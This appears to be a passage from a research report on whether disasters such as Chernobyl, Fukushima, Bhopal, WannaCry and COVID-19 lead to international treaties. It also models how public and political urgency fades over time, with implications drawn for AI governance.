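- 21 July to 15 August: experts from 62 states wrote both texts.
- 26 September: the IAEA's General Conference adopted them.
- 27 October: the notification convention entered into force, followed by the assistance convention in February 1987.

Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments. Watanabe's 1987 IAEA article, *Multilateral conventions*, lists the guidelines that the agency had issued on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Governments had chosen these guidelines instead of treaties after Three Mile Island, and the experts who drafted the 1986 agreements could build on them.

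The duties were also light. A state had to report an accident that might send radiation abroad, giving its time, place and likely course. A state asked for help had to answer promptly, but could decide for itself whether it was able to help. States could opt out of having disputes go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Each convention needed only three states to enter into force, where many treaties need dozens. The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

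A treaty on how to run reactors safely took far longer. The IAEA's staff had argued for one since the 1960s. Germany's environment minister proposed it at a conference in September 1991, more than five years after Chernobyl, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It obliges each party to keep an independent regulator, license its plants and report to the others at regular meetings. The drafters did not make the IAEA's detailed safety standards binding because they feared locking in rules that would need to change. With a five-year limit, this convention would not count as a result of Chernobyl.

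After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, ministers met in June and the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan in September. The first treaty proposal came in December 2013, when Switzerland submitted an amendment to the 1994 convention. The amendment would have required designers to aim to avoid releases that contaminate land for years, and it included the provision that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" (IAEA, *Summary Report*, 2015). Two thirds of the parties voting in spring 2014 agreed to hold a conference on it.

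The United States and Russia had the most at stake, as the largest producer of nuclear power and the largest exporter of reactors, and both opposed the amendment. Swissinfo, citing eight diplomats, reported that the two countries worked together to stop it even while they were at odds over Ukraine. Opponents argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015).

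On 9 February 2015 the conference concluded that consensus was impossible and adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. Under the declaration, parties should make improvements to existing plants where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable", and report on them at their regular meetings. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official judged that the goal of improving safety worldwide had not been met.

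The IAEA was available all three times, so it can't explain why only Chernobyl produced treaties, although it helps explain how quickly they were agreed. A gap in the law can't explain the difference between 1979 and 1986 either. Eklund had already pointed out in 1979 that countries had no duty to warn their neighbours, and had asked governments to create one. This contradicts The Option Space, which argues that Chernobyl exposed this gap and that Three Mile Island exposed no missing international rule. In 1986, however, fallout reached other countries and the Soviet Union kept quiet for two days, so governments could no longer treat notification as a domestic matter.

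Three accidents aren't enough to show that fallout across borders made the difference by itself, because other things had changed too. The agency had its guidelines, and the Soviet leadership had begun to favour openness. By 2011 the duties to warn and to help already existed. The remaining measures were expensive because they meant rebuilding working reactors, and most of the harm from Fukushima had stayed inside Japan.

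### Bhopal and WannaCry

The number of deaths did not decide whether governments made a treaty, since Chernobyl led to one when the earlier disaster at Bhopal had not. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal run by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people in the surrounding city. Chernobyl killed about 30 people in its first three months, though a conference ten years later put the eventual number of fatal cancers in the contaminated areas at around 6,600.

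Bhopal led to new laws in India on environmental protection and in the United States requiring companies to tell communities about dangerous chemicals. International law followed years later, when the UN's labour agency, the ILO, adopted a convention on the safe use of chemicals at work in June 1990 and one on preventing major industrial accidents in June 1993. Few states have ratified the second.

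At the IAEA conference that adopted the two Chernobyl conventions, one delegate suggested them as a model for the chemical industry. Watanabe reports that the UN Environment Programme had proposed similar conventions for chemical accidents by 1987. European and North American governments adopted a treaty of this kind in 1992, after a warehouse fire near Basel in 1986 had poisoned the Rhine through several countries. The gas at Bhopal had not crossed a border, so foreign governments could see the plant as a problem for India and the company.

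WannaCry, a malicious program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom, did spread across borders, reaching more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Wilkinson and colleagues estimated that it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances. Yet the attack was easy to stop. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and a researcher halted the spread on the first evening by registering a web address that the program checked.

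After WannaCry, Britain put the handling of cyber emergencies under central control. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the attack produced very little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. They credit it with clarifying which targets states should leave alone, but in a footnote they date the UN's norms on this to 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry can therefore at most have led governments to reaffirm those norms. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, more than seven years after WannaCry. The convention grew out of a long Russian campaign for a UN text on cybercrime, and the usual histories don't trace it to the attack.

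The quick repair may have mattered as much as the missing institution. Alarm fades sooner when a technician can end the danger in an evening, and WannaCry left no fallout to remind anyone. We can't tell from a single case which explanation is better.

### How a modest ozone treaty became a strict one

The list of disasters leaves out the ozone depletion that led to the Montreal Protocol, because nobody could identify a day on which it killed a thousand people. Many advocates of AI treaties still cite the protocol as an example, and much of its history came before the alarm about ozone.

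The science came first. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) recounts their worry that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. UNEP launched a plan of action in 1977, and some countries banned CFCs in spray cans. Producers fought wider controls for about ten years.

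In March 1985, governments then agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework that required little beyond cooperating on research and sharing information. It set no limits on CFCs, but the conference also gave UNEP a mandate to start negotiating a protocol that could. As Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out, the mandate came before the shock of the ozone hole, whose discovery British scientists published that May. In the case of Chernobyl, by contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency had no mandate to draft a treaty until after the explosion.

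Next, the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support limits on them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the shift to DuPont's economic interests, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a worldwide limit would open a market for substitutes that DuPont and a few rivals were best placed to make. If the US government was going to restrict CFCs anyway, DuPont also had reason to want the same rules for its foreign competitors. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) finds that DuPont and the British firm ICI did much to shape their governments' positions.

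The Option Space goes further, saying that DuPont had already secured profitable alternatives. That makes the change sound easier than it was, since DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after governments had signed the protocol.

The American government had not settled on a position either. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show strong disagreements inside the Reagan administration throughout 1986 and 1987. Negotiations began in late 1986 and ended when countries signed the protocol on 16 September 1987.

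The first version of the Montreal Protocol was modest. Industrial countries had to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and stop increasing their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years. Members also had to restrict trade in these chemicals with non-members, which gave producers and buyers a reason to want their governments to join.

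The procedure for changing the protocol made it strict. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which states must ratify. For chemicals already on the list, the parties can agree on a faster timetable at one of their meetings, and this adjustment automatically applies to every country that has ratified the protocol, according to EPA, the American environmental regulator. In 1990, less than three years after signing a 50 percent cut, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They also created a fund to pay developing countries' costs.

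The amendment that Switzerland proposed to the nuclear safety convention after Fukushima would have needed ratification by three quarters of the parties, and one of its opponents' arguments was the likely delay. If the convention had allowed the parties to tighten existing rules by a decision that didn't need ratification, opponents could not have used that argument. They would have had to object to the substance, as the United States and Russia might well have done.

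Whether the ozone hole caused the treaty is disputed. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, argued before a Senate committee that the treaty was preventive action, not a response to harmful events (Benedick 2005). Scientists did not prove that CFCs were causing the hole until March 1988, six months after the signing, and Benedick describes governments quickly strengthening the treaty after that. Maxwell and Briscoe nonetheless count the hole among the forces that shaped the treaty. Both can be right, because a frightening discovery can move politicians before scientists have explained it. Given the earlier mandate, the hole more likely affected the treaty's strength and date than its existence.

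### Testing the proposed conditions

From cases like these, The Option Space derives five conditions that make an agreement more likely after a warning shot:

- an established body that can bring governments together and draft a treaty;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm in several countries;
- political incentives that favour cooperation;
- a solution that is ready to use.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose four factors that overlap with these. Leaders have to frame the event as a shared crisis, someone with accepted authority has to be able to decide quickly, channels for carrying out decisions have to exist, and the main players' incentives have to align enough to keep a reform in place.

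The next table applies the five conditions to the six cases above. The entries are judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended.

| Case | Body ready | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Politics aligned | Solution ready | Treaty within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bhopal | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not until 1988 | Yes, expected | Yes | Partly | Yes |
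| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| WannaCry | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |

Clear evidence of the cause is the worst predictor of an agreement. It was present in three cases that produced no treaty in time and absent when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A ready body and a ready solution were both present at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, so they aren't enough to produce an agreement. They may not be necessary either, since the IMO set up its Legal Committee only after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground, and governments still adopted two conventions within three years.

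The perfect match between aligned politics and the outcomes is suspect because some of the ratings were largely inferred from the outcomes. Three Mile Island is rated "no" mainly because the Board rejected the conventions, and Chernobyl is rated "yes" mainly because governments adopted them. A forecast could use this condition only if someone measured it beforehand, for instance from official statements or the positions of the largest producers. In the ozone case, DuPont's public support for international limits in 1986 would have been such a sign.

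Wilkinson and colleagues drew their four factors from three case studies, treating the financial crisis as a success and COVID-19 as the failure to avoid. Yet only COVID-19 led to a treaty. Disputed origins, politicised expertise and a weak WHO delayed the Pandemic Agreement and diluted it, but didn't prevent it. This doesn't refute their paper, which is about governance in general, but it is a reason not to forecast a binding agreement just because the four factors are present.

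They also expect the best results from harms that hit all major powers equally. The *Torrey Canyon* polluted the coasts of Britain and France, and Chernobyl's fallout did little harm in the United States or China, but both disasters produced conventions open to the whole world. The US government didn't settle its position on the ozone treaty through quick decisions by a single accepted authority either, as its departments were still fighting over the treaty in 1987.

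Both lists rest on too few cases to separate one condition from another. The Option Space has five yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 32 ways, but it examines only four cases at length and mentions a few more in passing. Wilkinson and colleagues have four factors, which can combine in 16 ways, but only three full case studies. Both also hand-picked their cases. The Option Space chose well-documented events that people in AI governance already cite, and calls its result "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". Wilkinson and colleagues chose theirs to show different kinds of response.

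The fourteen disasters allow one slightly better test, which is whether the harm crossed a border. Three of the eight disasters that crossed a border led to a treaty in time, and none of the other six did. If borders made no difference, the chance that all three successes would fall among those eight is 8/14 × 7/13 × 6/12, or about 15 percent, so the pattern could easily be luck. But it fits the nuclear accidents, and there is an obvious reason for it, since a government that can solve a problem alone doesn't need a treaty. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a treaty in time at 4/10, or 40 percent, for a disaster that crosses a border and 1/8, or about 13 percent, for one that doesn't.

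Neither list includes the burden a treaty places on states, which may matter as much as anything on them. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree to warn one another about accidents and eight years to agree on general duties for running reactors. After Fukushima, they would not bind themselves to rebuild existing reactors. A forecaster who starts from 40 percent for a cross-border disaster should therefore go higher for a treaty that only requires states to report accidents, and well below 40 percent for one that makes them give up or rebuild something they already use.

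## Measuring how fast urgency fades

The Chernobyl conventions took five months, but when a treaty takes years, most of the people who were alarmed at the start have turned their attention elsewhere by the time negotiators finish. How much urgency remains by then depends on the measure used. Newspapers can stop covering a disaster within two weeks while the government is still spending money on it ten years later.

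At least five things fade after a shock, and researchers track each with different evidence.

| What fades | How researchers measure it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Articles published per day about the event | Later reporting on policy that no longer names the event |
| Public concern | Repeated polls, with web searches and page views as a daily substitute | People who still worry about a problem but no longer rank it first |
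| Leaders' attention | Hearings, testimony, bills, summit agendas and speeches | Private talks between governments |
| Money | Budgets, and what households spend on protection | Spending that continues out of habit |
| Formal mandates | Dates on which governments open, extend or end a negotiation | Delegates who keep meeting with no intention of agreeing |

### A simple model

The simplest model borrows the half-life from radioactive decay. If a measure of urgency loses half its value every h months, the share of the peak that remains after t months is:

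U(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose h is 3 months, a value chosen only for illustration. After 5 months, when governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions, 31 percent of the urgency would remain. After 14 months, the time the landmine treaty took, 4 percent would remain. After 41 months, the time between the mandate for the Pandemic Agreement and its adoption, less than one part in ten thousand would remain. Alarm about COVID-19 began well before the mandate, so counting from its start would leave even less.

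The same formula gives the length of a policy window. If governments make concessions only while urgency is above some share s of its peak, the window lasts h × log₂(1/s) months. With h at 3 months and s at one tenth, that is about ten months. A shock twice as alarming adds only one half-life, or three months, because the extra alarm takes that long to fade. Even a shock ten times as alarming would add only about ten months, so under this model, having a draft ready a year earlier would help more.

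If the model is roughly right, something other than public alarm must keep governments negotiating when an agreement takes 41 months to adopt. A large company may expect to gain from a common rule, as DuPont did in the ozone talks, or ministers may have promised a text by a certain date. Sometimes a permanent secretariat keeps drafting until the remaining concessions are small enough for governments to accept. A forecaster can look for these factors during the talks.

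### Coverage and searches

News coverage falls quickly. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 articles from the weeks around twelve American disasters and attacks between 2019 and 2025. Coverage peaked on the fifth day, at 8 percent of the period's articles for disasters and 9 percent for attacks, and was back at its baseline of about 3 percent a day after ten days. For comparison, an even flow of articles over the 38 days studied for each event would be 2.6 percent a day.

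The content of the articles also changed. By day 30, articles about disasters had moved from evacuations and deaths towards federal aid, and articles about attacks had moved towards legislation and court cases. Reporters therefore focused most on what governments should do when coverage of the event was at its lowest.

A treaty also needs attention in countries where the disaster didn't happen. *The Newsworthiness of Brazilian Distress* (2026) examined German news articles about landslides and wildfires in Brazil and found many spikes in coverage that lasted one or two days. A few stories kept coming back, including the Amazon fires and the collapse of the Brumadinho mining dam.

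Page views give a finer curve than articles. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, followed English Wikipedia pages for 300 days after earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. They described the daily views as the sum of two groups of readers:

views = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

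Here t is the number of days since the peak, C₁ and C₂ set the size of each group, and β and α set how fast each shrinks. The first group has a passing interest. Its β was about 0.4 in all five categories, so it halves in less than two days. The second group has a lasting interest and outnumbers the first from day 10 or 11 onwards. With a typical α of 0.3, each halving of this group takes ten times as long as the one before. Its views on day 10 take until day 100 to halve and, if the curve continues beyond the data, until day 1,000 to halve again.

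Attention to the Fukushima accident also faded quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan*, Sun, Kurosaki and McLellan (2026) used Google data on searches about nuclear power plants in each of the country's 47 prefectures. Searches fell to half their peak in about a week, to around 20 percent within five weeks, and almost to their earlier level within a year. A constant half-life of one week would have left only 3 percent after five weeks. People near the plant searched much more than people far away, but interest fell at a similar rate everywhere. This fits the model's assumption that a stronger alarm starts higher but doesn't fade more slowly.

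### Concern

Poll results change more slowly than search volumes. Gallup, the polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Rearranging the formula gives the average half-life between the peak and a later reading, h = t / log₂(peak / later reading). The last column below gives this half-life for Gallup's figures.

| Problem and event | Peak | Later reading | Average half-life |
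|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 46%, October 2001 | Below 10%, April 2003 | About 8 months |
| Terrorism, after Paris and San Bernardino | 16%, December 2015 | 4%, early June 2016 | 3 months |
| Guns, after the Columbine school shooting | 10%, May 1999 | 1%, January 2000 | About 2.4 months |
| Guns, after the Newtown school shooting | 7%, early 2013 | Below 1% within a year | About 4 months at most |

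The illustrative half-life of 3 months is therefore reasonable for the share of Americans who rank a problem first after a typical attack. These half-lives are rough, because a poll of about 1,000 people can't reliably distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent. If the true figure for guns in January 2000 was 2 percent, the half-life after Columbine was closer to three and a half months. The average also doesn't show how much of the decline can come early. The share ranking terrorism first fell from 16 to 9 percent in the first month after its 2015 peak, then took five more months to reach 4 percent.

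People who stop ranking a problem first may still worry about it. In January 2014, when only about 1 percent of Americans named terrorism as the top problem, 72 percent told Gallup that it was an important issue for Congress and the president to deal with that year. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, 58 percent of Americans were worried just after the 2001 attacks that they or a family member might become a victim of terrorism. The share fell to about 40 percent by the end of the year and stayed there for the next decade and a half. Fewer than 1 percent named terrorism as the top problem by August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern*.

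After Fukushima, public opinion in Japan turned further against nuclear power while searches fell sharply. Japanese polls cited by Sun and colleagues show clear opposition rising from 20–30 percent before the accident to 70 percent some months after it. Pew Research Center (2012) found that 70 percent wanted Japan to rely less on nuclear energy, far more than in the weeks after the meltdown. Opposition then declined slowly. In a later survey reported by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, 19.1 percent wanted to keep nuclear power at its pre-accident level or expand it, the highest share in ten years.

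A year after the accident, Gallup found American attitudes to nuclear power almost identical to those it had measured just before. A negotiator after such a disaster may face one government whose voters still care a great deal and many others whose voters have gone back to their earlier views. A similar split appeared within Japan, where from 2012 searches were again concentrated in the prefectures that hosted reactors.

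### Leaders, money and mandates

Birkland's studies of disasters are the usual model for measuring politicians' attention. He compared congressional testimony, hearings and legislation before and after each disaster, according to Deegan's *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making* (2003). Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare say he explained the differences by factors including media coverage, deaths and damage, and the number of people who mobilised to discuss the issue. These factors explained the differences better for earthquakes than for hurricanes. Counts of testimony, hearings and legislation can show that a disaster got Congress's attention, but hearings are too irregular to show precisely how many months that attention took to fall by half.

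Even a large disaster may never get onto national leaders' agenda. *Upsetting the agenda* (2015) examined more than two decades of meetings of the European Council, where the EU's heads of government set priorities, and found that only some foreign crises made the agenda, with man-made ones more likely to do so.

A newer crisis can also push out an older one. Researchers writing for Leiden Security and Global Affairs compared speeches at the UN General Assembly and found that words about COVID-19 were much more prominent in 2020 than in 2022, when leaders turned to Russia's war in Ukraine. Birkland describes a more damaging case. In an article summarised on his Scholars Strategy Network profile, he blames the turn to "homeland security" after 2001 for much of the lost capacity to manage natural disasters, which Hurricane Katrina exposed in 2005.

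A disaster's effect on spending can last much longer. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied how many American households bought flood insurance before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for places that have just flooded, so price changes don't explain a jump in purchases. After allowing for statewide changes, flooded communities had 8 percent more policies per person in the flood year than in the year before, and 9 percent more than that earlier level a year after the flood. The effect then declined steadily and was no longer detectable after nine years, which implies a half-life of roughly four years.

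The same rise and decline followed each new flood, and the cost of the flood made little difference. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance. Their increase was a third as large and lasted six years. The Public Policy Institute of California calls the general pattern the "flood memory half-life", as quoted by Inkstain (2011), a blog about water in the American West. Insurance is partly a special case, because homeowners get a renewal notice every year and only have to keep paying. Increases in government budgets can persist in a similar way. The Cato Institute puts the increase in American spending on domestic security after 2001 at well over $1 trillion.

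The choice of measure changes the forecast more than anything else in the formula.

| Half-life | What faded at about this rate | Left after 5 months | After 14 months | After 41 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Searches just after Fukushima | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| 3 months | Naming terrorism as the top US problem after the 2015 attacks | 31% | 4% | Almost none |
| 8 months | The same after September 2001 | 65% | 30% | 3% |
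| 4 years | Flood insurance | 93% | 82% | 55% |

A formal mandate stays in force until governments complete, withdraw or abandon it, so it has no half-life and the useful record is a list of dates. A mandate can remain in force after all interest in its subject has gone, and open talks are weak evidence of whether they will succeed.

Data on AI incidents need extra care because reports can arrive months after the event, and a burst of public interest can produce more reports without any rise in harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for the delay and uses Google searches to separate public interest from harm. It draws on a public database that held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them by October 2025. The trend can also depend on what the counts are compared with. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes on its incident monitor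 that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage while shrinking as a share of all AI news. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the incidents into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, while others have declined or come and gone.

Concern about a technology can also grow without any single shock. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two Swiss surveys from before and after chatbots became popular, and found that people had become less accepting of AI and wanted more human control. Two surveys are too few to show when this concern peaked or whether it has begun to fade.

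### Why one half-life isn't enough

Attention usually falls fast and then slowly. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007) had already found this among a million users of a news website, whose interest in new stories decayed more slowly than an exponential curve. A better model adds a second, slower part. Suppose that 80 percent of the initial urgency has a half-life of one month and the other 20 percent has a half-life of two years:

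U(t) = 0.8 × 2^(−t/1) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/24)

About 20 percent of the urgency then remains after 5 months, 13 percent after 14 months and 6 percent after 41 months. A single half-life of 3 months would leave more urgency at first and far less later. The slow-fading part would come from people with a lasting stake, such as victims' families, specialists and officials assigned to the problem. They may be able to keep a negotiation going, but probably couldn't make a reluctant government give up something valuable.

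New shocks renew attention. If urgency has a half-life of 3 months, 6 percent of it is left after a year, and a second shock half as alarming as the first would then bring the total back to 56 percent. The bombing of a French airliner nine months after Lockerbie was a second shock of this kind during the talks on plastic explosives. Repeated shocks don't necessarily produce weaker responses. Concern about terrorism reached 16 percent in December 2015, twice the previous spike, although Gallup had observed in 2014 that each spike since 2001 had been smaller than the last.

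The formula also leaves out deadlines, which make attention rise again as a date approaches. When ministers expect to sign something at a summit, negotiations can get more effort in the final week than in the whole previous year. Less visibly, the staff of standing bodies keep the drafts, organise the next meeting and brief ministers who took office after the disaster.

### Lost momentum or harder agreements

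Comparing how long treaties took cannot alone show whether negotiations lose momentum as urgency fades. If many were finished within a year or two and few after that, the reason could be fading urgency, or it could be that easy agreements finish first and leave the hard ones. An agreement that only required states to report nuclear accidents took five months, and would probably have been quick at any time when they were willing to negotiate.

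An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 100 negotiations that start together, 50 are easy, with a 10 percent chance of finishing in any month, and 50 are hard, with a 1 percent chance. These chances never change, so no negotiation loses momentum.

| Months since the start | Easy talks still open | Hard talks still open | Share of open talks that will finish in the next month |
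|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 12 | 14 | 44 | 3.2% |
| 24 | 4 | 39 | 1.8% |
| 48 | Fewer than 1 | 31 | 1.1% |

The finishing rate drops by two thirds in two years because the easy talks finish first. An observer who couldn't tell easy talks from hard ones would conclude that momentum had a half-life of about 15 months. The Wikipedia curve flattens for the same reason, since passing readers leave before committed ones.

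Gallagher faced a related problem with flood insurance. Fewer people were insured as the years passed, but that might have been because newcomers had never seen the flood, rather than because residents had forgotten it. Purchases returned to normal faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with many new arrivals didn't differ significantly from those with few, so the evidence didn't settle which explanation was right. A negotiation may likewise slow down because the ministers who lived through the crisis have left office.

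To separate the two explanations, a researcher would start with every mandate of a certain kind, including the failures, and rate each one's difficulty without knowing its outcome. The rating could consider what states would have to give up and how many had to agree. If the finishing rate still fell over time among equally difficult negotiations, that would be evidence of lost momentum, though not proof, because some difficulties only come to light once talks begin.

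Conferences postponed for reasons unrelated to the treaty, such as an epidemic in the host city, would make a cleaner test. If postponed talks ended in failure or weaker texts more often than comparable talks that ran on time, delay would be the likely cause. Drafts from a single negotiation can also help. If a country accepts a clause in the first year and rejects it in the third, without having learned anything new about its cost, fading urgency is a plausible reason. Researchers would have to check for a change of government, which could also explain the reversal.

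The closest case to such a test so far is the pair of nuclear conventions that the IAEA's Board rejected after Three Mile Island and governments adopted after Chernobyl. It shows that a new and worse accident can revive a rejected idea, but not that support declines month by month during talks.

A negotiation that has been open for three years is less likely to finish next month than one that has just begun, either because momentum decays or because harder agreements take longer. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a forecast, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to rush. If momentum decays, accepting a weaker text in the first year may be the only way to get a treaty. If the slow agreements are just the hard ones, rushing weakens the text and only saves time.

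## Timing the pandemic negotiations

After SARS in 2003, governments revised a set of binding rules. After Ebola in 2014 they created funds and programmes, and after COVID-19 they adopted a treaty that no state can yet sign. All three responses went largely through the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, so the lack of an institution can't explain why they differed.

### SARS and Ebola

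SARS, a severe pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials withheld information about it for months, and WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. The disease killed 774 people before it stopped spreading that July.

The International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report outbreaks, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever at the time. WHO's members adopted a much broader version on 23 May 2005, 26 months after the alert, and it entered into force on 15 June 2007, 51 months after it. States now had to report any event that might become an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO could also act on information from unofficial sources, so a government could no longer keep an outbreak off the agenda by not reporting it.

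This revision began before SARS. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, ordered it in May 1995, after outbreaks of cholera in Peru and plague in India. Eight years of work produced no agreed text, but governments then finished within about two years of the SARS outbreak, while bird flu was spreading in Asia. Adoption came 120 months after the mandate. SARS probably brought the date forward and strengthened the text, much as the ozone hole did for the Montreal Protocol.

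The legal form of the Regulations also helped. They bind every WHO member that doesn't opt out by a fixed date, so nobody had to wait for parliaments to ratify them.

Nearly all the deaths from Ebola were in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014. Afterwards, governments set up a WHO emergencies programme and a contingency fund with a target of $100 million. In January 2017, governments and foundations launched CEPI, a coalition to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases, with $460 million. Nobody opened treaty negotiations. A WHO review in 2016 found that states had failed to carry out the 2005 Regulations and advised against rewriting them. As after Fukushima, the basic duties already existed, and the remaining problems were too little money and poor compliance.

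### From emergency to adoption

The COVID-19 negotiations have a full set of dates.

| Step | Date | Months since the emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an international emergency | 30 January 2020 | 0 |
| More than twenty national leaders call for a treaty | 30 March 2021 | 14 |
| A special session of the Assembly gives the mandate | 1 December 2021 | 22 |
| Negotiators receive the first full draft | 1 February 2023 | 36 |
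| WHO ends the emergency | 5 May 2023 | 39 |
| The Assembly amends the Health Regulations and extends the treaty talks | 1 June 2024 | 52 |
| Negotiators agree on a treaty text | 16 April 2025 | 62 |
| The Assembly adopts the WHO Pandemic Agreement | 20 May 2025 | 63 |
| The amended Regulations enter into force | 19 September 2025 | 67 |
| The Assembly extends talks on the missing annex | 19 May 2026 | 75 |
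| Deadline for the annex | May 2027 | 87 |

More than a third of the time to adoption passed before governments had a mandate to negotiate. If alarm had halved every three months, less than 1 percent of it would have remained by December 2021, but the pandemic kept producing new shocks. For example, WHO named the Omicron variant three days before the special session opened.

The mandate set a deadline of May 2024. The Assembly met that month without an agreed treaty and gave negotiators up to another year. It did adopt amendments to the Health Regulations, which governments had been negotiating separately for two years. These defined a "pandemic emergency" and created a mechanism to coordinate funding and a committee to oversee implementation. The United States rejected the amendments, which took effect automatically in September 2025 for states that had not.

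The final week of treaty talks was in April 2025. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that negotiators worked for over 24 hours without a break on the last day, and that the final obstacle was the transfer of technology to poorer countries. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the text on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next day.

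The pandemic did not clearly speed up this negotiation. According to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), WHO had used the same treaty-making power only once before. That earlier treaty, on tobacco control, followed decades of deaths from smoking but no sudden disaster, and it took four years from the mandate in May 1999 to adoption in May 2003. The Pandemic Agreement took 41 months, about seven fewer, and governments were able to adopt it only because they postponed its hardest part. If they settle that part in May 2027, the complete text will have taken 65 months.

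COVID-19 is a narrow failure in the count of disasters, which excludes new versions of existing agreements, such as the amended Regulations. If the amendments counted, COVID-19 would be a success at 52 months, and the estimate from Laplace's rule would rise from 25 to 31 percent. Governments are therefore likely to update a binding agreement they already have sooner than they reach a new one.

### The missing annex

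The agreement provides for a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. A country that found a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences with laboratories abroad. In return, manufacturers would hand over part of the vaccines, tests and treatments they developed from this material. Governments accepted this principle in 2025 but left the rules to an annex, including those on who may see the data, what users must sign first and how WHO would enforce the contracts.

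The resolution adopting the agreement (WHO, 2025) allows states to sign it only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. This condition is probably meant to preserve bargaining power, because if states could ratify now, richer countries would secure the duties to watch for and prevent outbreaks without having settled how they would share vaccines. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, left the hard part until after the signing.

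The dispute is mainly about when a user of the data becomes legally bound. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that many poorer countries want scientists and companies to register and sign a contract with WHO before they see any data, while wealthier countries want the data to stay open because researchers studying a new virus need to combine its sequence quickly with other data. The drug industry points to January 2020, when Chinese scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus in a public database and vaccine developers could start work almost at once.

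The African countries have proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data would stay with the countries or regions that collected them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A manufacturer would have to accept their terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

James Love, who directs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, would attach the conditions to products instead. Anyone could use a sequence, but some countries would require a company to sign a contract before selling a vaccine made with it. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the Third World Network, another non-profit, told NPR that WHO would then be chasing companies years later, when they could refuse. Under Love's plan, a company that refused could not sell the vaccine in those countries. Whether that would be enough to make companies sign depends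 on how many large markets required the contract.

Governments had planned to finish the annex by May 2026. In March they added a week of talks at the end of April (WHO, 2026), but they still had no text when the Assembly met. On 19 May the Assembly extended the talks for up to a year and allowed for a special session in 2026 if negotiators finished early. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that Brazil and Botswana wanted to finish within the year, while many other states warned against rushing.

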